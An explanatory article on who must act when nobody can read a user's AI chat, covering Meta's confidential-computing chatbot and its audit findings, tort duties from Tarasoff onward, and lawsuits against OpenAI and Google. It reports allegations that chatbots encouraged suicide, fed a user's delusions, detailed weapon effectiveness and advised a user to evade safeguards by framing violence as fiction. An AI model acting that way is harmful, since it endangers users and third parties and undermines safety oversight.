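# Who holds the duty to intervene when no human can see a conversation with an AI system

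## Who can read a conversation with an AI system, and how can everyone be shut out?

An unreadable conversation is an exchange with an AI system that nobody can read at the company that makes the model, the organisation that offers it to users, or the company whose machines run it. Some services prevent this access by contract, others by hardware and encryption. People have good reason to want this privacy, since they ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. But a user may also write about dying or hurting someone, and then the people who might have noticed the danger cannot see it. It is unsettled who has to act in such cases, and whether anyone can. This kind of danger differs from misuse such as hacking, where the user wants the model as a tool.

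In a hypothetical case, a health insurer offers its members a support chatbot built on a leading AI company's model and run on a cloud company's machines. The insurer has promised never to read the chats, and the AI company keeps nothing after the model has answered. At 2 a.m. a member writes that they intend to die by morning and describes the plan. In another version, the member intends to kill a former partner, gives the partner's name, and describes that plan instead.

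The model answers either way. Its answer may help a member who is thinking of suicide, because the person in danger is the one reading it. The former partner isn't reading the conversation, and only someone outside it could warn them, so it matters a great deal who was able to see what the member wrote.

### The companies involved and what each can see

The AI company in this case is the *model provider*, which develops the model and sells access to it, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The insurer is the *deployer*, the organisation that contracts for a model and offers it to its own users. The cloud company is the *host*. One firm can fill all three roles. Meta develops the model behind Meta AI, offers the assistant in its own apps and runs it on its own servers.

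Encrypting the text on its way to the server does not keep any of them out. A leading language model needs more computing power than a phone has, so the user's words have to travel to a server, where the model needs them in readable form. Meta (2025) acknowledged in an engineering post that AI run on servers ordinarily requires users' requests to be visible to the provider. How much each company can see depends on the kind of service.

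| Kind of service | Model provider | Deployer | Host | What keeps people out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chatbot | Can read chats and stored history | Usually the same company as the provider | Could reach text on its machines | Company policy |
| Zero data retention (ZDR) | Processes readable text, keeps no copy | Can read whatever its own app records | Could reach text during processing | Contract |
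| Customer-held keys | Processes readable text; needs the customer's key for stored copies | Controls the key | Stores encrypted copies; could reach text during processing | Contract during processing, encryption in storage |
| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | Encrypted text only | Encrypted text only, unless its app copies the chat | Encrypted text only | Hardware and verified software |
| Model on the user's own device | Nothing | Nothing, unless its app sends the chat out | No host | The text stays on the device |

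OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes arrangements that let business customers control the keys that encrypt their data. The member's insurer is the customer here, so its key would protect the stored copies from outsiders, but the insurer could still open them.

Running the model on the user's own device shuts the companies out most completely. Meta (2026) describes a scam alert for WhatsApp whose model runs on the phone, and the content of messages never leaves it. To tell whether the feature catches real scams, Meta receives only anonymous totals, with enough statistical noise to hide any one person's contribution. This approach suits a small model with a narrow job, but an insurer that wants a leading model to hold a long conversation about a member's health has to use a server.

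In every row, the chat remains readable on the phone. A spouse who picks up the phone may see the chat, and the member can screenshot it or show it to a nurse.

### Promises not to look, and systems that cannot

Zero data retention is the best-known contract of this kind. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) sets out the terms for eligible business customers. OpenAI does not retain prompts or responses after it has processed a request, and its staff cannot review them. The text still passes through OpenAI's systems in readable form, and automated safety checks evaluate each request during processing.

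Such terms have exceptions, and companies change them. ZDR does not cover images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. The company keeps those for manual review because US law requires it to report such material, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. In 2026, Anthropic made a broader exception, requiring business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic later softened the rule.

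Courts can override a deletion policy too. OpenAI's consumer app offers temporary chats, which do not appear in the user's history. The company says it may keep them for up to 30 days for safety. In 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep those chats, as well as chats that users had deleted, Axios reported.

In the insurer's case, only promises keep the companies from reading the member's words. Those words pass through the insurer's own app and are readable, while the model works on its answer, on machines that the provider or the host controls. Any of the three could see the next such message by changing its software settings and its terms, but it could not recover last night's message if nobody kept it.

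The operator of a service that is blind by design has no such setting to change and would have to build and release different software. Meta set itself the requirement that any attempt to weaken its system's confidentiality must either stop the system from receiving data or become publicly discoverable. Meta can still withdraw the feature or replace it with a readable one, so the difference from a contract is partly one of degree. But changing the design takes engineering work and, if the safeguards hold, leaves a public trace, whereas a company can stop honouring a contract overnight and in private.

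### How Meta's Incognito Chat works

The most prominent chatbot of this type is Incognito Chat, which Meta launched on 13 May 2026 and announced in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*. It is text-only and works in WhatsApp and the separate Meta AI app. WhatsApp already encrypted messages between people so that Meta could not read them, but questions to Meta AI reached Meta's servers in readable form, as the early legal analysis *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains. Incognito Chat instead sends questions through Private Processing, a system Meta first built to summarise unread messages and suggest wording.

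That system is built around a trusted execution environment, a part of a server that the processor's hardware seals off. Other software on the machine cannot see inside it, and neither can the machine's administrators. Meta uses AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips that support this. Most of what follows comes from *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), Meta's technical white paper on the whole platform, which it last updated in October 2026.

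The phone first obtains an anonymous credential, a token that proves the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one. It then sends the encrypted request through a relay run by a separate company, Fastly. Fastly can see the phone's internet address but cannot read the request, and it removes the address before forwarding the request to Meta.

In an emergency, hiding who is asking matters as much as hiding the words. Even if something inside the system detected a plan for suicide and alerted Meta, Meta would not know whose plan it was or where to send an ambulance. The anonymity is limited, though, because for some features the phone uses the relay only to set up the connection. Later traffic goes straight to Meta, which may then see the user's internet address.

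**Attestation.** Before the phone sends any of the user's words, it checks the hardware and software at the other end through a procedure called remote attestation. The AMD chip computes a fingerprint of the software that has started inside the TEE and puts it in a report signed with a key unique to that chip. The phone verifies the signature against AMD's root key, which comes with the app, and checks that the software appears in a log of approved releases that Cloudflare, another outside company, maintains and signs. The report must also include a random number that the phone has just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.

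**The temporary key.** The chip's report also contains a digest of a public key the TEE generated for this connection, which ties the encryption to the machine the phone has just checked. The phone and the TEE use that public key to set up a temporary key that only they hold, so the relay and Meta's ordinary servers cannot decrypt the text they carry.

Inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), software decrypts the message and passes it to the language model, which at launch was Meta's Muse Spark. Safety classifiers, which score text for dangerous content, also run there, and Meta cannot see their results. The answer returns to the phone encrypted.

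The TEE writes nothing to disk and deletes the text from memory after each request, so the phone sends the history again with each new message. Closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and removes the context, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026). If the insurer's chatbot worked this way, a member could write about dying at 2 a.m., lock the phone and come back at 3 a.m. with an innocent-sounding question, and the model would answer with no record of the earlier exchange.

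The design deliberately leaves two ways for Meta to receive readable text from a conversation. A user can report an exchange, which sends its contents to Meta. The model can also search the web when it needs current information. It can write up to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long, and these leave the TEE in plain text for Meta's ordinary servers and then a search company. Meta does not link the queries to the user's identity, and users can switch searching off. Still, if a user asked for a crisis clinic in their town that was open at night, a few words about the emergency could reach Meta in readable form.

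### What the auditors found

Meta hired two security firms to examine Private Processing before its release. Both reported in August 2025, more than eight months before Incognito Chat appeared, so they examined the system it is built on but not Incognito Chat itself.

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), based on twelve weeks' work, lists 28 issues, of which eight are high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains the most instructive ones, which all concern attestation. The system loaded some configuration settings after the chip had taken its fingerprint of the software. A malicious insider at Meta could have used such a setting to start extra code that logged every message to a secret server, and phones would still have accepted the attestation.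 The fingerprint also left out the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. An attacker in control of the host could have supplied false tables listing a fake device with permission to read the TEE's memory.

The other two flaws could have left old weaknesses exploitable. Phones accepted the version number that the chip's firmware reported for itself, so outdated firmware with published security holes could have passed for current. The attestation report also contained no fresh data from the phone, so an attacker who broke into a single TEE once could have copied its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and collected the messages of everyone who connected to it.

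Meta fixed these problems. Before launch, it resolved 16 of the 28 issues completely and four in part. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were of low or informational severity, and gave a written justification for each. Trail of Bits judged that the errors were in the implementation, not in the idea of a TEE, and that other deployments would probably repeat them. That should worry an insurer or a clinic more than Meta, because a smaller organisation that buys a "confidential" chatbot may get the same gaps without the two audits.

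The second firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days in the first half of 2025 reviewing the message-summarising service. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reported 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and put off one low-risk repair because of planned development. One of the flaws it fixed was that Meta itself supplied the keys phones use to encrypt requests sent through the relay, so it could have singled out a user by giving them a unique key. An outside company now distributes those keys. The reviewers also confirmed from the source code that the service keeps no user data after processing.

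Bakos Lang and colleagues acknowledged that users must still trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in the parts of the system that are not open source, to guard its signing keys, and not to collude with Fastly or Cloudflare. Those two companies have contractual duties to Meta but none to WhatsApp's users, so the main deterrent is the damage to their reputations if they were caught colluding. Bakos Lang and colleagues also noted that the whole system depends on AMD and Nvidia technology, which is fairly new and has an imperfect record. Meta's white paper adds that AMD excludes certain side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a chip's observable behaviour, from the scope of its protection, and that the memory on the Nvidia chips is not encrypted.

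The public log has drawn separate criticism. It is meant to let outsiders confirm that Meta's servers run the software Meta has disclosed. In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined 40 of the log's sections, one for each type of component. TechRepublic reported that 30 were still at their initial count and ten had never been initialised. Each signature from Cloudflare should raise the count by one, and Meta describes weekly releases for some components, so one would expect the counts to have risen if the log were in regular use. The finding casts doubt on whether the outside check was working at that time, but it is not evidence that Meta could read anyone's chat.

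Meta also describes the log as "a simple log", without the tree of linked hashes that many transparency systems use to let outsiders detect a deleted or altered entry. Parts of the log are private. Researchers can obtain the programs, but Meta withholds the models and the system prompts, which are the standing instructions to the model. This gap is small for most privacy questions but larger for a suicidal user, because an outsider may be able to verify that the user's words stay inside the TEE but not check how Meta has instructed the model to answer them.

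All the remaining ways into the system are attacks or breaches of trust, and none of them would help in a rescue. A safety worker at Meta has no procedure for opening one person's chat. Meta built the system so that nobody can target one user without trying to compromise the whole system. This design protects users well against spies and stalkers, but it is equally effective at keeping out an employee who is worried about a user.

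### Who else offers such a chat

Apple announced a related service, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024, before Meta's launch. It runs requests to the Apple Intelligence features on Apple's servers. Christakis and Swire consider its architecture essentially the same as Meta's, because both use sealed hardware and attested software and give the operator no readable text. They found Meta's launch new in its scope, since it offers open-ended conversation with a chatbot inside an app that billions of people use.

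Temporary chats in ChatGPT, Claude and other services look similar to the user and stay out of the user's history, but the provider receives them in readable form, can run safety checks on them and, in OpenAI's case, may keep them for up to 30 days. In May 2026, Christakis and Swire left open whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would follow Meta. They saw no great technical obstacle, since Apple and Meta had shown that the engineering works for consumer products.

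In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people should have a fully private mode for personal agents that even Meta could not access. A month later Fried (2026) reported in *Meta's new motto* that Meta was preparing such a mode for Muse, its new assistant, which handles users' emails, finances and health data, and a similar one for its AI glasses. Neither was available yet. Muse's default settings still allowed Meta to train its models on users' interactions, and people who used Meta AI through Facebook or Instagram did not get all of the new protections.

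### How this differs from encryption between two people

Meta presents Private Processing as a way to preserve the level of privacy that WhatsApp users already have with each other. Those users rely on end-to-end encryption (E2EE), in which only their own devices hold the keys. WhatsApp relays text that it cannot decrypt, and this protection requires no special hardware in a data centre.

A chatbot does not fit this scheme easily, because the company's own model is one of the two ends. If OpenAI encrypted a chat between a user and ChatGPT in the ordinary way, it would still hold the keys at its end. Meta moved the "end" into the TEE, which Christakis and Swire call the closest functional equivalent to E2EE for a service that has to compute on a server. They note that the user then depends on the sealed hardware and its manufacturer, the correctness of the code inside, and an independent relay.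 Two people on WhatsApp need none of these to keep Meta out of their messages. Meta also becomes the source of answers it cannot inspect, whereas in a chat between two people the users write everything themselves.

An encrypted message from one person to another still reaches a human who may be able to help if the sender is in danger. If the insurer's member had written to a sister at 2 a.m., the sister could have called an ambulance or phoned the former partner, even though WhatsApp could not have read the message. The member wrote to a model instead, so no human received the message.

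## When must a company act on a danger that it can read about?

In most English-speaking countries, reading about a danger does not by itself create a legal duty to act on it. A sister who gets an alarming message at 2 a.m. may feel bound to call for help, but the law does not require it of her. A company whose staff can read its users' chats starts from the same position. The duty arises only if the reader has some particular connection to the danger or to one of the people in it. The lawsuits pending against OpenAI are largely about whether a chatbot company has such a connection.

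### No general duty to rescue

Common law, which judges in England, the United States and most of Canada have built up case by case, treats failing to help people differently from harming them. A strong swimmer who watches a stranger drown owes the family nothing. Under section 314 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law on civil wrongs that judges often follow, knowing that another person needs help does not by itself create a duty to give it. Under section 315, nobody has to stop a third person from hurting someone, or warn the victim, without a special relationship to one of the two. France and Germany, by contrast, punish people who fail to help in an emergency when they could have done so safely.

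The exceptions appear in the later *Restatement (Third)*. Under section 39, someone whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm has to take reasonable care to prevent or limit that harm, even if the conduct was blameless. For example, a driver whose truck breaks down across a dark road has to warn the traffic behind. If the health insurer's chatbot had encouraged the member to kill the former partner, or helped with the plan, the companies behind it could not easily argue that they were bystanders with no duty to act.

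Section 40 lists special relationships with the person in danger, such as a school's with its students or a hotel's with its guests. Section 41 lists special relationships with the person who poses the danger, such as a parent's with a young child, a jailer's with a prisoner, or a mental-health professional's with a patient. Neither list mentions insurers or software companies, though judges can add to both.

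A person can also take on a duty by starting to help. Under section 42, the helper must then act with reasonable care if carelessness would leave the other person worse off than no help at all, or if that person relies on the help. Section 43 extends this duty to outsiders whom the help was meant to protect. Suppose the insurer told its members that a nurse checked every chat for signs of crisis. A suicidal member might then write to the chatbot instead of phoning a crisis line. If no nurse read the chat, the insurer would have trouble arguing that it owed the member no duty.

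Several legislatures have begun to add statutory duties for chatbots. Where no statute applies, a plaintiff has to show that one of these exceptions applies to the company.

### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty

The entry for mental-health professionals comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman whom the therapist could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians concluded that Poddar should be confined, and they notified the campus police orally and in writing. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar killed her, and her parents sued the clinicians, the police and the university.

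The court held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim if the therapist determines, or should have determined by the standards of the profession, that the patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. The therapist's relationship with the patient was enough to create a duty to a woman the therapist was not treating.

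The claim against the police failed because they had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff, even though they had received the clinicians' warning and had questioned Poddar themselves. A company like OpenAI can use that part of the ruling to argue that it, like the police, saw the warning signs but had no relationship that required it to act.

The judges disagreed about how far the therapist's duty should go. Justice Stanley Mosk accepted the duty in this case because the clinicians had predicted violence, but he objected to holding therapists liable for violence they should have predicted but did not. Justice William Clark dissented, arguing that patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or withhold information from their therapists, which might lead to more violence.

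Legislatures and courts have since both expanded and narrowed therapists' duty to act on a patient's threat. A 1985 California statute limits a therapist's liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that allow therapists to disclose a threat without requiring it, and four that recognise no such duty.

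Much of the disagreement among courts is about whether the victim must be identifiable. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a juvenile in custody had said that if released he would kill a child in the neighbourhood. The county released him, and he did. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn, because he had not threatened anyone whom the county could identify. Washington's Supreme Court, by contrast, held in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016) that a psychiatrist's duty can extend to anyone the patient might foreseeably harm, named or not. The Texas Supreme Court refused to adopt any duty to warn in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), where a patient had told a psychiatrist that he wanted to kill his stepfather and later did so.

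In the insurer's case, a licensed therapist in California who heard the member name the former partner and describe the plan would have to act. If the member had said only that they wanted to shoot people, that therapist might have no duty to act, but a therapist in Washington might still have one.

### Why the law treats suicide differently

*Tarasoff* concerns a victim who does not know about the danger, but a suicidal person already knows, so warning them achieves nothing. Helping them means treating them, restraining them or telling somebody else, and the last two override the wishes of the person the duty is meant to protect.

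In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a psychiatrist had recorded that a young patient was suicidal but did not tell her parents, and she later died of an overdose. California's Court of Appeal declined to extend *Tarasoff* to require a warning to the parents. It reasoned that confidentiality should give way when a patient threatens violence to others, but that the risk of self-harm did not justify requiring psychiatrists to breach it. The psychiatrist still owed the patient competent care, which may include taking steps to prevent a suicide.

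In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors, who had no clinical licence, had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. Earlier cases had imposed a duty to prevent suicide mainly on hospitals and others who had the person in their care and some control over them. A chatbot company is more like a pastor who talks with a suicidal young man for months than like a hospital, so *Nally* is an obstacle for families who argue that the company should have called someone.

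This may be one reason the suicide cases rely so heavily on other claims. The parents of Adam Raine, who was sixteen, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT advised their son on methods and offered to help with his suicide note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The product liability claim treats OpenAI as the maker of a dangerous product, so the family does not have to show that the company had a duty to rescue a stranger.

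*Gavalas v. Google*, which a father filed in March 2026, comes closer to the question of rescue. According to the complaint, Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged Jonathan Gavalas to take his own life so that the two could be together. Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted or suspended it. Lior sees a possible breach of a duty to protect the user, and suggests that even adults could name an emergency contact when they start using a chatbot. This would answer part of the objection in *Bellah*, since the user would have chosen in advance who should be told.

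### The Tumbler Ridge case

The fullest test of these rules concerns danger to others, and it begins with an earlier attack. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a republished New York Times report, describes how a soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself on New Year's Day 2025 in a Tesla Cybertruck packed with explosive material outside a hotel in Las Vegas. The gunfire set off the explosives. After the police identified him, an investigator at OpenAI checked whether he had used ChatGPT and found that he had asked it about explosives five days before the attack.

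OpenAI then created an internal alert channel called AutoInvestigator, at a time when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. An automated system assesses worrying activity by users and raises an alert when someone seems to be moving towards something more frightening.

In June 2025 the monitoring flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar, a user in British Columbia whose chats discussed gun violence. The company considered telling the police but decided there was no imminent, credible plan to hurt others. It banned the account for breaking its rules and told no one outside the company.

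The plaintiffs claim that two OpenAI reviewers believed there was a real danger of serious violence and urged the company to alert Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia's government, which has filed its own suit, says the company's leaders rejected the recommendation (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). If a court accepts this account, OpenAI's staff had made the kind of prediction that even Justice Mosk thought was enough to give a therapist a duty to warn.

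Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the authorities after the shooting. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police to the banned account.

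The mother of a wounded twelve-year-old sued OpenAI in British Columbia's Supreme Court in March. *Tumbler Ridge victims' families sue OpenAI* (Sagan, 2026) reports that seven families filed suits on 29 April in federal court in California, where the company is based. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (OPB, 2026) reports that students, teachers and others who were present filed thirty more on 2 September. David Eby, the province's premier, blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation.

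OpenAI first tried to move the cases to British Columbia, arguing in September that they concerned the province's policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules could limit some families' compensation to little more than funeral costs.

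Later that month the American magazine Mother Jones reported that, in the chats, ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) describes the political reaction, which included a call from British Columbia's attorney general to change the Criminal Code. The federal government pointed instead to its digital safety bill, C-34. In November Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had also praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made with a 3D printer and advised on improving it.

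These reports could change the legal basis of the case. Until September the main accusation was that OpenAI had read about a danger and kept quiet, which requires the plaintiffs to find an exception to the no-rescue rule. If ChatGPT's answers made the attack more likely or more deadly, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI helped to create the danger. They would then need *Tarasoff* much less. That argument would also work for chats nobody can read, because it depends on what the model wrote rather than on what an employee saw.

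On 18 November, OpenAI filed a motion to dismiss all 41 suits. The company says that it had no duty to warn the police, and that conversations with chatbots deserve the same constitutional protection for speech as books and video games. The speech defence fits the claims about ChatGPT's answers better than the claim that employees should have called the police.

### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI published its rule on the day the Raines sued, in a post called *Helping people when they need it most*. When its systems detect a user who is planning to harm others, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the conversation and can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may refer the case to law enforcement. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

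In 2025 OpenAI's practice followed the division between *Tarasoff* and *Bellah*, although the company denies that either line of cases binds it. It soon made an exception for children. In September 2025 Altman wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, would contact the authorities.

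After the shooting, OpenAI told Canada's minister for AI in a letter that it had made the test for threats to others more flexible. A user might be dangerous without having discussed a target, a method and a time in the chat. The earlier test had required something close to the complete plan that the insurer's member describes, and few people about to commit violence will tell a chatbot all of that.

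Outsiders cannot check how the company applies the new test. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) found that companies disclose almost nothing about their criteria for police referrals, the number of cases or the error rates.

American law mostly leaves the decision to the company. The Stored Communications Act, a federal statute from the early days of email, generally forbids communications providers to disclose what their users write. It permits disclosure in emergencies that threaten death or serious physical injury, but does not require it. The exception is child sexual abuse material, which providers must report. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, said the team's reports to law enforcement were primarily about such material when Marple worked there.

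It is uncertain whether the Act covers chatbots. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the Act as a reason to keep the Tumbler Ridge chats secret, but that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found on 3 December 2026 that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If it does not apply, a company that wants to warn a victim faces one fewer legal obstacle.

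### What the courts have decided so far

The rulings reported up to early December 2026 do not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning. Corley's order concerned secrecy and set 8 December for the release of the chat logs, except the parts about weapons and explosives. Corley also called ChatGPT's responses to a self-identified minor with mental-health problems "a central issue in these cases", which suggests the court will look at what the model wrote as well as what the staff failed to do.

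In a second case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to Courthouse News, her estate's executor says that ChatGPT accepted and built on his delusions, including the belief that people were trying to kill him. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related federal suit while similar claims went ahead in state court. That decision was about which court should hear the claims.

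A San Francisco stalking case is the closest a judge has come to ordering protection for a named person. A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, saying she was in immediate danger from a former boyfriend who would return to ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order is temporary and does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

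The plaintiff accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment, the claim people bring against someone who lends a car to a known drunk. She argues in her complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that OpenAI had to take reasonable care in deciding whether to "provide, restore, or continue access" for users it knew or should have known were likely to be dangerous. She says she had given the company direct and detailed notice that included the user's name. OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation.

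Under this theory, the company must take the tool away from a dangerous user. This is a lesser duty than a duty to warn, and it does not require anyone to predict violence from a transcript. The theory also suits private services better than *Tarasoff* does, because a frightened former partner can write to the insurer or the model provider even if neither can read the chats.

OpenAI is asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder for OpenAI to say it could not have known in the Tumbler Ridge case, because employees had read the chats and argued about them.

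### Should Tarasoff apply to AI companies?

Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school in Tumbler Ridge, argued in a court filing of 29 October that OpenAI had a responsibility like a psychotherapist's, because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law.

The answer is correct about the licence, but judges created the *Tarasoff* rule before it became a statute. A court could create a similar duty for a new relationship if the same reasons applied. Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) reproduces a comment in which law professor Ryan Calo wondered whether a therapist's obligation to warn might be appropriate "to the extent that someone is substituting chat for a therapist".

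On this view the duty would depend on how a person uses the chatbot. The company would owe it to someone who confides in the chatbot every night, but not to someone who only asks for recipes. That is fair in principle but hard to apply for a company with hundreds of millions of users, which would have to work out which of them it was in effect treating as patients. *Nally* also weighs against this view, at least for suicide, because the court refused to impose a therapist's duties on pastors who were doing something very like therapy.

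Lior makes the fuller case for extending therapists' duty to protect to AI companies. Like therapists, these companies have special knowledge of the risks that particular users pose. They also have less reason to stay silent, because a general-purpose chatbot company makes a much weaker promise of confidentiality than the professional one a therapist breaks by warning a victim. A duty to protect would let courts ask the familiar question of whether a company behaved reasonably, without first settling whether software is a product and what makes it defective.

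The argument from weak confidentiality works for ordinary ChatGPT accounts but not for the insurer, which has promised its members that nobody will read their chats and may have attracted them with that promise. A duty to disclose would weaken those members' trust, much as Justice Clark feared it would weaken patients' trust.

Predicting violence is a more general difficulty. Trained clinicians are poor at telling which patients will become violent, and a reviewer at an AI company has usually never met the user. Sean Zadig, the chief information security officer at Yahoo, said that judging a threat means researching where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they have the means to carry it out. Marple thinks a chat is in some ways easier to judge than a search query because it contains much more text, but a chat can also be fiction, fantasy or a researcher's test.

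A company that fears liability for every missed threat will report more of them. OpenAI has said it worries about sending police to harmless people, because an interrogation can be distressing. Marple suspects that the company is also reluctant to report because reports would show how its product had contributed to the danger. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warned that police cannot do much with reports that are not timely, relevant and actionable. The number of false alarms would depend on error rates, but when real attackers are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct reports.

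Marple would still have the police decide which threats are credible. He proposes that chatbot companies file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do for transactions that may involve crime. Zadig objects that companies required to search on the government's behalf could become its agents. Their searches might then violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects people in the United States from unreasonable searches, and courts might throw out the evidence.

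These objections apply most strongly to a duty to search everyone's chats for danger, and less to a duty to act sensibly once trained staff have read a chat and concluded that someone is likely to be killed. Lior favours a narrow duty of roughly the second kind and considers the Tumbler Ridge case relatively straightforward, because the classifiers flagged the content and people reviewed it.

Even that duty would leave open what a company should do. Press accounts of the June 2025 chats mention gun violence but no intended victim, so there may have been nobody to warn except the police. A therapist with the same information might not have been liable under the California statute. Nobody has proven that a call to the police in June would have prevented the shooting eight months later.

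A plaintiff could try the exception for people who start to help, since OpenAI had set up a monitoring team that found the account. But people in Tumbler Ridge could hardly have relied on monitoring they probably knew nothing about, and OpenAI described its referral rule in the August post, two months after the ban. The plaintiff would have to show that closing the account without reporting it left the town in more danger than if nobody had looked, for instance because Van Rootselaar moved to a second account that OpenAI failed to catch.

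The narrow duty would matter for the insurer only if someone could review the messages. A classifier could still flag the member's message at 2 a.m., but nobody could read the message to check whether the flag was right. Whether an unread flag counts as knowledge is a separate question.

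## What did the dispute over encrypted messaging settle?

Messaging companies faced this problem before chatbot companies did. WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's iMessage use end-to-end encryption (E2EE), so the company that delivers a threat or an abusive photograph cannot see it. Governments, police forces and child-safety groups have argued with these companies for more than a decade about what the companies owe victims. It is now fairly well settled in the US and the EU that a company must report certain dangers once it learns of them. It is still disputed whether a company must keep the ability to learn of them. Nearly all the laws and lawsuits on that question concern child sexual abuse, and few address suicide or threats to kill.

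### Duties that begin with knowledge

The main American rule is *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code. A provider that obtains "actual knowledge" of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that makes the reports available to police. If the provider learns that such an offence is planned or imminent, it may report it but does not have to. The section does not require providers to monitor their users or search for the material.

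In 2024 the U.S. Congress passed the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act*, which extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, so it now covers some written conversations as well as images. For providers with at least 100 million monthly users, the maximum fine for a first wilful failure to report rose from $150,000 to $850,000. Congress did not change the wording about searching, either in 2024 or when it amended the section again in December 2025, as the history in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers* shows.

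A company can therefore obey the law and report almost nothing. In 2023 Apple made 267 reports, Google 1.47 million and Meta more than 30.6 million, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials*. Encryption explains little of this gap. End-to-end encryption is optional for iCloud photos, so Apple holds the keys to most customers' photos. It does not search them for known abuse images, while Meta and Google do search their services.

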